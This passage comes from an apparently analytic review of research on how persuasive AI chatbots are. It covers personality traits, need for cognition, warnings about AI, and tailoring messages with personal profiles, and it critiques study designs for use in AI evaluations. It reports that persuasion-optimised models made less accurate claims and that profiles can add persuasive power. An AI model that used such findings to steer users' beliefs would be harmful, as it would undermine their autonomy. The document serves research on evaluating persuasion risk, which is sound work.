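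Defenders can answer that the roles aren't arbitrary, because they depend on how much people are thinking, which experimenters can control by distracting participants or changing how much the issue affects them. The theory is therefore testable in a laboratory, but it is less useful for ordinary conversations, where nobody knows how hard each participant is thinking.

Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) question whether there are two routes. They give the two-route models great credit for explaining why factors such as a source's expertise matter only in some circumstances, but they propose that a single process can account for this. On this view, people use whatever evidence they have the motivation and ability to handle, and a professor's recommendation is evidence for the exam just as rising test scores are. In the 1981 experiment, students could take in the source's credentials at a glance,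 while the arguments filled a recording. Perhaps students with little at stake relied on the source because it was easy to use, and would have relied just as much on a short, simple argument.

The ELM's defenders can point out that their theory already allows that careful thinkers may treat expertise as evidence, so the two accounts often predict the same result. Telling them apart requires experiments with brief arguments and long, complicated information about the source. The dispute mainly affects what AI evaluations should measure in a transcript. If Kruglanski and Thompson are right, how hard a point is to follow may matter more than whether it counts as an argument or a cue. Under either account, people who enjoy thinking should respond more to demanding arguments.

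### The Big Five

The best-known positive result for the Big Five concerns matching messages to the recipient's personality. Hirsh, Kang and Bodenhausen (2012) wrote advertisements for the same phone that appealed to different traits, for example by presenting it as exciting for extraverts, and asked people how persuasive they found each one. *A Persuadable Type?* (Nai, Schemeil and Valli, 2023) cites this work as showing that matching makes a message substantially more persuasive. A 2022 meta-analysis by Keven Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues, which covered messages matched to people's motives more generally, also found that matching helps on average.

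These are fit effects, so they don't imply that extraverts are easier to persuade. Nai and colleagues found that people's ratings of how persuasive an advertisement is don't always match how much it changes their minds.

The study recruited 1,199 Americans online in 2018 and asked for their opinions, on a 0–10 scale, on free trade and on slowing the economy to fight climate change. Each participant then read a counterargument attributed to unbiased experts, rated how reasonable it was, and gave their opinion again. On each issue, about 43% moved towards the counterargument, nearly half did not move, and 8 or 9% moved away from it.

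The researchers had predicted that open and agreeable people would be easier to persuade, and that extraverted, conscientious and emotionally stable people would be harder. Only the prediction about conscientiousness held, and the effect was weak and significant only when they combined the two issues. Conscientious people were less likely to change their opinions even though they rated the counterarguments as more reasonable than others did. Among people whose opinions changed, extraverts were more likely to have switched sides, and agreeable people were less likely to. Openness and emotional stability had no clear relationship with persuasion.

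Even these modest results should be interpreted cautiously, because the study had no control group. When people answer a second time, careless answers tend to drift towards the middle of the scale, which in this study was also the direction of the counterargument. The researchers made this problem worse by excluding people who had moved away from the counterargument. For example, if an argument persuaded nobody, but 20% of people carelessly moved two points towards it and 20% moved two points away, excluding the second group would make a quarter of the remaining people appear persuaded. A trait associated with careless answering would then look like one that makes people easier to persuade.

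The statistical model also adjusted for how reasonable people found the counterargument, so the result for conscientiousness compares people who found it equally reasonable. Since conscientious people tended to find it more reasonable, their overall resistance may be smaller than the result suggests.

Other studies have mixed findings. The table compares the findings of Nai and colleagues with earlier ones that they or Abuelezz and colleagues cite.

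| Trait | Nai and colleagues | Earlier findings |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | Less likely to change opinion | More open to appeals to consistency and to returning favours |
| Agreeableness | Less likely to switch sides | More open to appeals to authority, consistency and liking |
| Extraversion | More likely to switch sides | Less likely to change attitude when facing opposing views |
| Neuroticism | No clear relationship | More open to following the crowd, but less likely to fall for phishing |
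| Openness | No clear relationship | Less open to appeals to authority and to following the crowd |

Some of these findings may not actually contradict each other. An anxious person could follow the crowd more and still be wary of strange emails. An agreeable person may give way to a friend but not to an anonymous expert report. Other differences may be due to chance, especially since several teams, including Nai and colleagues, measured each trait with just two questions. In either case, correcting an evaluation score using results from one kind of persuasion could make the score for another kind less accurate.

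### Why ordinary messages show so little variation

Political scientists who test many messages on broad samples usually find that people respond similarly. Coppock (2016) reports on 20 experiments in which political information shifted opinions by small amounts, in most cases for at least ten days. He divided people by standard demographics, initial attitudes and combinations of the two, and found no group whose opinions moved away from the information. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) analysed 59 experiments on political advertisements and found small effects regardless of context, message, sender or receiver.

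These findings are compatible with a real interaction between need for cognition and argument quality. In the equation, the difference that one standard deviation of need for cognition makes to a given message is

$$b + dQ$$

A psychologist who wants to detect $d$ writes one message at $Q = +1$ and another at $Q = -1$. The weak message uses arguments that the psychologist already knows will fail, which no campaign would pay to broadcast. If real advertisements lie between 0 and 0.5 on this scale, and $b$ is zero, the hypothetical 3.2 points shrinks to between 0 and 1.6. The interaction is as strong as before, but the messages vary too little in $Q$ to reveal it.

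Comparing demographic groups would shrink the difference further, because party, age, race and gender are poor substitutes for need for cognition. If two groups differed by a fifth of a standard deviation in need for cognition, even the effects of the experiment's strong message on them would differ by only about 0.6 points. Democrats and Republicans could therefore have the same average response even if people within each party respond quite differently from one another.

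Fit effects can disappear in a similar way. If half the advertisements in a set suit extraverts and half suit introverts, extraversion will have no overall relationship with persuasion, even though it matters for each advertisement.

The size of the average effect also limits how far these results extend to AI. Suppose one group responds 50% more strongly than another to any attempt at persuasion. If an advertisement moves the less responsive group by 1 point, the gap between the groups is half a point, which most experiments would miss. If a conversation moves that group by 10 points, the gap is 5 points. Small differences in response to a thirty-second advertisement are therefore weak evidence that a long conversation with a persuasive AI would affect everyone about equally.

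## Who changes their mind when the persuader is an AI?

Two large 2026 studies of conversations with AI seem to disagree about who is open to persuasion. Carrillo and colleagues followed 770 Italians through four weekly conversations and concluded, in their title, that language models can persuade "only psychologically susceptible humans". Hackenburg and colleagues ran 18,978 conversations in which 6,923 people talked to an AI or a human, and found that AI was the better persuader in nearly every group they checked. Much of the disagreement arises because Carrillo and colleagues asked people how much they felt their opinion had changed, while Hackenburg and colleagues measured how much more persuasive AI was than humans.

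### Talk2AI and self-reported change

The Italian project, Talk2AI, ran in spring 2025. Each participant got one topic (climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation) and one model, from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek or Mistral, and kept both for all four weeks. Before every conversation, they answered eight questions about their trust in language models, six about need for cognition and ten about the Big Five traits. They then wrote at least 50 words about their view of the topic and had a ten-turn conversation with the model.

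Afterwards, they rated how much the conversation had changed their opinion, on a scale up to 100. People who trusted language models more reported more change, and trust was the strongest predictor. Agreeable people, extraverts and people high in need for cognition also reported more change. Together, the predictors in the main statistical model explained 17.4% of the variation in the ratings.

Personality accounts for only part of that 17.4%. The same model included the topic, the AI, age, education, money troubles, the emotional tone of both sides and the number of logical fallacies each side committed. Adding a personal baseline for each participant raised the explained share to 55%. So some people reported more change than others week after week, mostly for reasons the questionnaires did not capture. They may have been more persuadable, or they may just have tended to push sliders to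 the right. Many answers were exactly 0, 50 or 100.

A random forest, a machine-learning method that averages many decision trees, gave similar results and explained 34% of the variation. Each person contributed four sessions, so this figure may be too high if the team trained and tested the model on sessions from the same people.

A bigger problem for the title is that everyone in Talk2AI talked to an AI about their topic. There was no control group. Let $T$ be 1 for people who discuss the topic with the AI and 0 for people who have a neutral chat, and let $X$ be a person's trust in AI, measured from its average. Their answer to the question about opinion change is then roughly

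$$\text{reported change} = \alpha + \beta T + \gamma X + \delta TX$$

Trust moderates the AI's effect only if $\delta$ is not zero. The term $\gamma$ is the extra change that trusting people would report even after a neutral chat. Because $T = 1$ for everyone, the relationship between trust and reported change is $\gamma + \delta$, and no analysis of these data can separate the two. For the word "only" in the title to be accurate, the effect on people with low trust, $\beta + \delta X$, must also be about zero, and nobody can estimate that without a control group either.

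The answers also don't show which way an opinion moved. In one sample record from *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), which describes the dataset, a participant discussing climate change was still 100% convinced of their initial arguments but put their change of opinion at 50. That makes sense if the conversation added detail to a view they already held, but most people wouldn't call it persuasion. The researchers don't report giving the models a side to argue for. They gave each model hidden instructions to point out fallacies in the participant's arguments, keep its replies to about 100 words and never let the user change the subject. In their analysis, Carrillo and colleagues recommend treating the answer as a sense of having been influenced, not as a direct measure of lasting change in belief.

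Some of the trait results could come from a tendency to agree with statements in general. Carrillo and colleagues found that the six need for cognition items split into two groups, which they call seeking and diligence. Agreement raises the score on all four seeking items, such as preferring complex problems to simple ones, and lowers it on both diligence items. Questionnaires often split like this when some participants agree with whatever they read. These participants would also score high on trust in AI, where most items count agreement as trust, and they might well overstate how much their opinion had changed. Agreeableness overlaps with trust more directly, because one of its two items measures whether the participant generally trusts others.

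The study also lost most of its recruits. Of the 2,644 people who registered, 814 finished all four conversations and 770 passed the quality checks. If people who dislike AI were more likely to drop out, the study has little data on the people described in its title as beyond persuasion.

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, support the finding about trust by citing two earlier experiments in which people who distrusted AI changed their views less after talking to it. The finding about need for cognition is less certain, because another 2026 study, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, suggests the opposite. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually an AI, that argued for an assigned answer. Those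 who scored high on need for cognition resisted persuasion best.

The elaboration likelihood model (ELM) is consistent with both results. People who enjoy thinking might gain more from a conversation that examines their reasoning and also be harder to talk into a wrong answer to a physics question. If so, high scorers should resist wrong answers more than right ones. The researchers found only limited evidence that true answers were easier to argue for than false ones, and the advantage appeared only among participants who were already very confident. Comparing the resistance of high and low scorers separately for true and false answers would show whether high scorers were evaluating the arguments or were just stubborn.

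### AI's lead over human persuaders

Hackenburg and colleagues had a control group. Their human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey participants to professionals. The "selected laypeople" were about the top tenth of 1,154 people who competed in a four-round persuasion tournament. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and most of them returned for another experiment after eight hours of coaching that included practice against the AI.

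| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The team then checked whether the lead depended on who was being persuaded. Across 49 overlapping groups, AI's lead was statistically significant in 45, where it ranged from 3.3 to 9.0 points. Of the 14 characteristics that defined the groups, only initial agreement and knowledge of the issue changed the lead after a correction for the number of tests. The lead was 8.7 points for people at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 points for those at the 75th, perhaps because people who already agree have less room to move. It was 7.0 points for people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 points for those who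 knew more.

The result for knowledge fits the ELM, which holds that knowledge helps people examine arguments. It also fits a simpler explanation, that people who know little about a policy have more to learn from an AI that supplies dozens of facts.

The characteristics were demographic, political and psychological, but the paper's main text does not list the psychological ones. The result is therefore evidence that traits in general have little effect on AI's advantage, but it does not rule out an effect of need for cognition or any particular Big Five trait.

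More importantly, a characteristic can change how far an AI moves people without changing its lead. In the equation that split an effect into a part for the persuader ($\mu_m$), a part for the group ($\pi_g$) and a remainder ($\varphi_{mg}$), subtracting the human effect from the AI effect in the same group gives

$$\text{lead}_g = (\mu_{\text{AI}} - \mu_{\text{human}}) + (\varphi_{\text{AI},g} - \varphi_{\text{human},g})$$

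The term for general persuadability, $\pi_g$, has cancelled out. Suppose humans move introverts by 5 points and extraverts by 9, while AI moves them by 11 and 15. Extraverts are much easier to persuade, but AI leads by 6 points in both groups, so a test of whether personality affects that lead would show no effect. Hackenburg and colleagues could have obtained the same results even if some people were far more susceptible than others, so their study does not refute the claim in the title of Carrillo and colleagues' paper.

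The cancellation hides a group's greater susceptibility only if the group moves a fixed number of points further whoever is talking. If the group instead moves 50% further than others, humans who move others 7 points would move this group 10.5, and an AI that moves others 13 points would move it 19.5. The AI's lead would grow from 6 points to 9, which a large enough study would detect. So the lack of other moderators is some evidence against large proportional differences between the groups that the team defined.

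Researchers could settle this without a new experiment by comparing the studies' AI and control groups among people who score high and low on each psychological characteristic. The team has published data and code for its analyses.

The lead is the right thing to examine when ranking persuaders. These results support using an average to conclude that current AI persuades better than these humans in text conversations, but they give weaker support for using one to compare two AI models. A trait that shifted the comparison by 2 points could reverse a 1-point lead but not a 6-point lead, and leading models are often only about 1 point apart.

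### Are the AI's many claims arguments or a cue?

The number of checkable claims in a conversation was the best clue to why AI did so well, accounting for 89% of the differences in average effect across 13 combinations of study and persuader. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to the debaters' message length and pace (about 50 words, sent after a delay of about a minute and a half), it made about two-thirds fewer claims, its effect fell by 4.2 points, and it no longer outperformed the coached debaters.

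The 89% describes averages for whole conditions, so it doesn't show that the number of claims predicts how far one person will move. The number of claims also can't fully explain persuasion across conditions. Coaching raised the debaters' count by 1.6 claims, or 54%, which implies they then made between four and five per conversation. The slowed-down AI made about 12 but was no more persuasive than the debaters. Either the debaters chose their claims more carefully, or something else about talking to them made them as persuasive as the AI.

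Tom Stafford, a psychologist at the University of Sheffield, argues that these results are good news about human reasonableness if facts are what persuade people. His commentary is discussed in Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters*. In the ELM's terms, he assumes that people treat the claims as arguments and weigh them.

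If people weighed each claim and discarded the false ones, the number of accurate claims should predict persuasion at least as well as the total number. It did worse, accounting for 75% of the differences between conditions. However, participants' sense that their partner had lied had a correlation of only 0.05 with the share of inaccurate claims, so they may have been thinking carefully about bad information. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, the published version of the team's 2025 experiments, checked 466,769 claims from 19 models and found that the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

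Participants' ratings are just as ambiguous. Slowing the AI down lowered their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points each, and lowered their ratings of enjoyment and feeling understood by about half as much. This suggests that the information mattered more than the AI's warmth, but someone who skims a long message and assumes that so many facts must make a good case would also rate the arguments highly.

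Testing the ELM properly would require varying the number of claims separately from their quality. The same model could make either 10 or 30 claims, using either strong or weak arguments pretested on other people. If people treat the number of claims as a cue, 30 weak claims should persuade those low in need for cognition more than 10 weak ones. Among high scorers, the extra weak claims should help less, and might even backfire by giving people more to object to. If people instead weigh all the claims as arguments, additional strong claims should sway high scorers the most. In this experiment, a need for cognition questionnaire would show how the AI persuades people as well as whom it persuades.

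### What faded after ten months

The follow-up five to ten months later offers another test. If the AI's long messages, which arrived in under a second, gave people less chance to question each claim, the ELM predicts that the AI's effect would fade faster than that of human persuaders.

Among the 2,782 participants who rated their attitudes again, the effect of AI persuasion fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), about 14% of its original size. The effect of human persuaders fell from 7.3 points to 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9), about 5% of its original size and no longer distinguishable from zero.

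That is the opposite of what the theory suggests for hurried readers, but the estimates are imprecise. If human persuaders had also kept 14% of their effect, their remaining effect would have been about 1 point, well inside the human confidence interval. The strongest evidence is that AI was still ahead by 1.5 points (0.5 to 2.4) at the follow-up. AI could be ahead only if the share of its effect that it kept was more than 57% (7.3 ÷ 12.9) of the share that humans kept. The follow-up therefore rules out AI having kept only half the share that humans did, but AI's effect could still have faded somewhat faster.

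Even a precise estimate of how much opinion change fades would leave it uncertain whether participants had thought the issue through, since thoughtful opinions fade too. Splitting the follow-up results by need for cognition would reveal more, since Haugtvedt and Petty found that high scorers' new attitudes lasted longer. If high and low scorers showed no difference on the day but differed months later, that would suggest that some participants had thought the issue through.

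In a separate experiment, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or a professional fundraiser. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised donations by 21 pence and the fundraisers by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

### Beliefs about AI that can change

In both the ELM and the Big Five, people differ in fairly stable characteristics. But experiments in 2026 found that changing what people believe or know about an AI can also substantially change how much it persuades them.

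*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI and others they were talking to a person, but a language model wrote every reply and always argued against the participant's initial view. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

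Tomaino attributes this to a belief that AI can't be persuaded. In pilot studies, many people said an AI's position was fixed in advance, or doubted that it could hold an opinion at all, so they saw little point in defending their own. Since the researchers randomly assigned what people believed about their partner, that belief must have caused the difference in persuasion. The role of arguing back is less certain, because the researchers didn't randomly assign how much participants argued, and people who are already starting to agree with a view also argue against it less.

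If Tomaino is right, this may have affected both of the larger studies. The Talk2AI website encouraged people to challenge the AI by offering ready-made replies, including one for asking whether the AI was sure. That could have protected people who would not otherwise have questioned its claims. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants rated the slowed-down AI 7.5 points more human-like than the fast one. The slowed-down AI may have been less persuasive partly because people argued with it as they would with a person, and not only because its messages were shorter and slower.

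Experience also changes how people respond. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation. They learned to follow a reliably helpful AI 67% of the time and a reliably unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the unhelpful AI persuaded people 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%. How much people relied on the AI therefore depended heavily on whether they could check its record, and an evaluation that consists of one conversation about a political opinion is unlikely to measure this effect.

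Orchinik and Rand tested whether a short warning makes people harder for an AI to persuade. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, an AI tried to change participants' views on housing policy or on one of 15 other political topics. Before the conversation, some participants read that language models "can be 'prompted' to persuade or manipulate" and may present information selectively. The warning cut the change in attitudes by 48% (37% to 59%). Telling people which side the AI would argue for made no detectable further difference.

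The AI usually argued against people's initial positions, so some of the movement in the unwarned group probably came from careless answers drifting towards the middle of the scale. A warning would not prevent that drift, so it may have removed more than half of the real persuasion. But some participants may have guessed that the researchers wanted them to resist, and not reported a change they felt.

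The experiments also bear on trust, the strongest predictor in Talk2AI. The warning lowered people's general trust in generative AI by only 0.8 points out of 100, a difference that could be due to chance, and the confidence interval extends only to a fall of 2.4 points. The warning reduced attitude change by an average of about 2.1 points. For lost trust to explain all of that, even a 2.4-point fall would require each point of trust to add almost 0.9 points of attitude change. Someone 30 points more trusting than another person would then move about 26 points further, but the average movement without a warning was only about 8 points. So the warning must have worked mainly in some other way, perhaps by making people recognise an attempt to persuade them and argue back. However, participants gave their second trust rating after the conversation, which may have restored some of the trust they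 lost because of the warning.

A person can therefore trust AI in general and still resist a particular AI once they suspect its motives. Evaluators who want to account for differences between people might learn more by asking participants what they think the AI is trying to do than by asking whether they are extraverted. A consent form that mentions persuasion could also act as a warning and lower every model's score. And because beliefs about an AI's motives can change much faster than personality, a new model might score lower than last year's only because the public has become more wary.

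## Does tailoring to personality make an AI more persuasive?

Testing a model without personality data may understate how persuasive it can be, and the size of the error depends on how much the data add. Suppose a model moves people 10 points without a personality profile, and a laboratory treats anything above 12 points as dangerous. If a profile adds 5 points, the laboratory will approve a model that can move people 15 points once someone gives it a profile. If a profile adds only half a point, the laboratory can usually leave profiles out of its tests.

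Published estimates of what tailoring adds range from nothing to a large advantage, partly because researchers have compared tailored messages with very different alternatives.

### Choosing the comparison message

A common design compares a message that matches the recipient's trait with one written for people at the opposite end of that trait. Any difference may come from the matched message attracting people, the mismatched one putting them off, or both. In an invented example, half the audience is extraverted and half introverted.

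| | Effect on extraverts | Effect on introverts |
|---|---|---|
| Exciting advertisement | 8 | 5 |
| Calm advertisement | 3 | 4 |

The average effect is 6 points if everyone gets the advertisement written for their personality and 4 points if everyone gets the wrong one. Sending everyone the exciting advertisement would average 6.5 points, so the campaign would do better without using the personality data.

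Let $\tau_{ag}$ be the effect of appeal $a$ on group $g$, and $w_g$ the group's share of the audience. The most that knowing people's groups can add is

$$\text{gain} = \sum_g w_g \max_a \tau_{ag} - \max_a \sum_g w_g \tau_{ag}$$

The first term is the result when each group gets the appeal that works best on it, and the second is the result when everyone gets the single appeal with the highest average. In the example both terms equal 6.5, so the gain is zero. The gain is positive only if different groups have different best appeals. It can't be negative, because a persuader can ignore the profile. An AI that does worse with a profile than without one has therefore used it badly.

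A trait can affect how well a message persuades someone without being useful for tailoring. Strong arguments have a bigger advantage over weak ones among people high in need for cognition, the tendency to enjoy effortful thinking. But if strong arguments work at least as well as weak ones on everyone else, the best policy is to send everyone strong arguments. Knowing the trait would help only if something that appeals to one group makes the message less persuasive to another, such as technical detail that low scorers find tedious.

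*How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion* (Xu, Zhou and Zhao, 2026) found a similar pattern in real messages. GPT-4 wrote pairs of short texts promoting things such as a flu vaccine or a music festival, one for people high on a Big Five trait and one for people low on it. Chinese participants then judged which text in each pair was more persuasive. In the first study, high and low scorers differed as predicted in only one of four pairings. GPT-4's smartwatch text for people high on openness had called the watch a "timepiece of art" and neglected its practical functions. When the researchers told GPT-4 to keep the main selling points the same in both texts, the predicted differences appeared in most comparisons.

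For the music festival, however, participants as a whole preferred the text written for extraverts, by 0.65 to 0.74 standard deviations. The largest gap between high and low scorers on any topic in that study was 0.68 standard deviations. Even a gap that large would put the average introvert's preference only about 0.34 below the overall average, so the average introvert would still have preferred the extraverts' text to the one written for introverts.

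### Matched advertisements

*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports seven small studies with 1,788 participants in total. In one, 120 people compared iPhone advertisements that GPT-3 had written for people at opposite ends of each personality trait. Open, conscientious and extraverted people tended to prefer the advertisements written for people like them, but agreeableness made no detectable difference. The researchers suggest that agreeable people may respond more to persuasion in general, whether or not it matches their personality.

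In another study, 320 people each saw only one version of an iPhone advertisement. They rated it as more effective if it matched their extraversion, but the match had no detectable effect on how much they would pay.

The final study compared personalised advertisements with generic ones. Its 297 participants had completed a personality questionnaire months earlier, and ChatGPT wrote advertisements tailored to each person's most extreme trait. People who first saw the personalised advertisement offered $117 more for a weekend in Rome than people who first saw a generic one, on a scale up to $2,000. Personalisation made no detectable difference to what people offered for a pair of Nike trainers.

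But the generic advertisement was not necessarily the best untailored one. ChatGPT wrote it in response to a basic request for a short advertisement for a weekend in Rome. All three personalised examples printed in the paper are longer, and a longer, more vivid description might raise what people will pay whatever their personality. Showing some participants an advertisement written for a different personality would have tested this.

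Political advertisements produced smaller effects. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) had GPT-3 and ChatGPT rewrite real advertisements to appeal to people high or low in openness. For each model, about 800 people in the UK rated the persuasiveness of ten advertisements. With ChatGPT's versions, each extra standard deviation of mismatch between a person's openness and the advertisement lowered the rating by 0.03 points on a five-point scale. With GPT-3's versions, the effect was about 0.01 points and could have been due to chance.

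The researchers argue that small effects add up. In their simulation, removing a typical mismatch persuades about 2,500 more people out of every 100,000. They counted someone as persuaded if their rating of the advertisement crossed the midpoint of the scale, which is a much smaller change than switching a vote. No one in the two AI experiments saw an untailored version, so some of the benefit may come from avoiding a bad match.

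Telling people that a message is tailored to their personality doesn't seem to remove its persuasive advantage. Matz and colleagues told some participants that an AI had written the advertisements for particular personalities, and this did not detectably weaken the matching effect. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) tested pop-up warnings on personality-tailored political advertisements in three studies and found that the tailored advertisements remained more persuasive despite the warnings. So an AI with a profile of someone's personality might still be more persuasive even if that person knows about the profile.

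### Ratings and changes of opinion

*Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026) measured both how persuasive people found a chatbot and how far it changed their opinions. In the study, 1,000 people in the UK talked for three to five minutes with a GPT-5 chatbot that had either an outgoing or a reserved manner. The chatbot argued for or against a position, such as higher taxes on the rich.

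Participants rated a chatbot that shared their opinion as more persuasive, but they changed their opinions more after talking to one that disagreed. The study had no control group, so some of that change may have been careless answers drifting towards the middle of the scale. But the high ratings probably reflect agreement more than influence. An evaluator who used ratings to measure the effect of tailoring might give a high score to an AI that tells people what they already think.

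The chatbot's personality had almost no effect on participants' opinions. They moved towards its side by about 0.20 points whether it was outgoing or reserved, and matching its extraversion to theirs had no detectable effect. Introverts did not prefer the reserved chatbot, and they trusted it less than extraverts did. However, the experiment varied the chatbot's manner and did not test whether choosing arguments that appeal to extraverts would persuade them more.

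### Personal facts and political opinions

Hackenburg and Margetts measured opinions and included untailored messages. GPT-4 wrote a message of about 200 words on one of four political issues for each of several thousand Americans. The model received one to nine facts about the recipient, such as age, religion and party, or the same number of incorrect facts, or no facts. The table gives the effects in points, relative to a control group that read no message.

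| Issue | No personal facts | Correct facts | Incorrect facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for NATO | 8.4 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.9 | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| Digital privacy | 6.4 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Renewable energy | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Average, weighted by precision | 6.2 | 4.8 | 3.1 |

On NATO, GPT-4's messages were more persuasive when they were written without any personal facts. These messages beat those based on correct facts by 2.8 points, and those based on correct facts beat those based on incorrect facts by 4.7 points. Both differences were statistically significant. A study that compared only correct and incorrect facts would have reported a large benefit from tailoring, even though tailoring made the messages less persuasive.

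Across the four issues, the 1.4-point disadvantage of correct facts could have been due to chance. The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about −3.6 to +0.9 points for the effect of supplying them, so a small benefit remains possible. The prompt also told GPT-4 to use the facts when choosing its arguments, tone and style. A persuader free to ignore them might have avoided the losses on NATO and China. However, the untailored message was only GPT-4's first attempt. The comparison would have been harder for tailored messages if a campaign had tested several untailored ones and kept the best.

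Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found no clear benefit from tailoring. In two experiments with about 1,800 Americans each, GPT-4 argued against participants' views on immigration or on how schools teach controversial topics. Most of its approaches moved people by 2.5 to 4 points. Messages tailored to demographics and political views did about as well as generic ones. Six-turn conversations also did about as well as generic messages, although the researchers had expected them to persuade more by making people think harder, as the elaboration likelihood model (ELM) describes. The experiments could reliably detect only differences of about 2 points or more, so they would probably have missed a half-point gain from tailoring.

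In their reply to Teeny and Matz, Hackenburg and Margetts wrote that they expected other experiments to find advantages from personalisation. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) found such an advantage. In the experiment, 900 Americans debated either another person or GPT-4 on topics such as school uniforms. Some opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

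The paper's headline result is that GPT-4 with these facts raised the odds of greater agreement by 81%. But the comparison is with human opponents who had no personal facts, so it combines the effect of the facts with any advantage GPT-4 had without them. GPT-4 without the facts raised the odds by 22% compared with the same human opponents, although that difference could have been due to chance. The contribution of the facts is the ratio of the two:

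$$\frac{1.812}{1.219} \approx 1.49$$

The facts therefore raised the odds by about 49%. The p-value for this comparison was 0.04, which implies a confidence interval from about 2% to 117%. Each version of GPT-4 took part in only 150 debates, so the true benefit could be anywhere from trivial to very large.

The debate format may also have made the facts unusually useful, because participants argued a randomly assigned side and their arguments were a poor guide to what they believed. In an ordinary conversation, the AI could learn more from the person's own words. The researchers expect that personality traits would have increased the benefit, but they did not test this.

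### The most precise estimate

The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, with 76,977 participants in the UK, were large enough to detect small gains. The researchers tried three ways of personalising the conversations. In the first, they put the participant's initial rating of the issue and written explanation of it into the model's prompt. In the second, they trained models on past conversations together with this information and nine demographic and political facts. In the third, they gave the same personal data to a reward model, a second model that predicts which of several possible replies will be most persuasive.

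On average, personalisation added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points, an increase of about 5%. No method of personalisation added more than 1 point in any experiment. The table compares personalisation with other ways of making the models more persuasive.

| Change | Added persuasion (points) | Effect without the change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.43 | 8.5 |
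| Reward model, open-source models | 2.32 | 7.3 |
| Reward model, leading commercial models | 0.63 | 9.8 |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence | 2.29 | 8.3 |
| Ten times the training computation (projected) | 1.59 | 10.6 |

Asking the model for facts and evidence increased persuasion about five times as much as personal information did. Prompts based on psychological strategies, such as reframing an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a 0.30-point increase in persuasion, so personal information added about as much as one or two extra claims. This comparison is rough because the researchers did not vary the number of claims directly.

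Post-training, the further training a model receives after learning from large amounts of text, also affected persuasiveness. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their post-training were 3.5 points apart. But the researchers' own reward model added only 0.63 points to the leading commercial models, not much more than personal information did. A team testing one of those models might therefore increase its persuasiveness nearly as much by supplying a profile as by using this kind of specialised training.

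Hackenburg and colleagues interpret the small benefit of personalisation as support for theories in which people respond to messages in similar ways. This interpretation is reasonable and fits Coppock's argument about parallel persuasion. But the personal information did not include personality traits, and the AI could also adapt to each person in the comparison group during their conversation.

### What the AI can learn without a questionnaire

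A simple model shows how much those two features could matter. Suppose one appeal moves a person by $\mu + sN$ points and another moves them by $\mu - sN$, where $N$ is their score on a trait in standard deviations from the mean. Both appeals have an average effect of $\mu$. An AI that can estimate $N$ can choose the better appeal for each person. If scores follow a bell curve and the estimate has a correlation of $r$ with the true score, the average gain is

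$$\text{gain} = s\,r\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.8\,s\,r$$

If $s$ is 2 points, perfect knowledge of the trait adds 1.6 points. Demographic facts with a correlation of 0.2 with the trait add 0.3 points, so experiments that supply demographics could find almost no effect even when the trait matters. A good questionnaire, with a correlation of 0.9, adds 1.4 points to a one-off message. But if a short conversation already gives the AI an estimate with a correlation of 0.5, that estimate adds 0.8 points, and the questionnaire adds only another 0.6.

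These numbers are invented, and the model assumes that both appeals work equally well on average. If one works better overall, as with the festival texts, the gain is smaller. Still, the model shows how a trait could matter for a static advertisement while a questionnaire about it adds little to a conversation. It also shows why personality data could add more than the 0.43 points.

Knowing what a person fears about a topic may help an AI persuade them more than knowing their demographics or traits. *Personalized Persuasion Through Conversational AI* (Xi, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 813 people in China, who discussed genetically modified food with a chatbot based on DeepSeek-V3. The researchers gave the chatbot each participant's demographics, their view of the risks, both or neither.

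Attitudes became more favourable in all four groups. Only the chatbot with both kinds of information was significantly more persuasive than the one with neither, by 0.19 points on a seven-point scale (p = 0.031), or about 3 points on a 0–100 scale. The researchers conclude that personalisation works only when it combines both.

Their results don't establish that combining demographics and risk views has a special effect. Demographics alone added 0.06 points and risk views alone added 0.11, for a total of 0.17, nearly as much as the two added together. Each estimate has a standard error of about 0.09, so chance could easily explain why only the combined result was statistically significant. A standard correction for three comparisons would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017, and the combined result would miss it.

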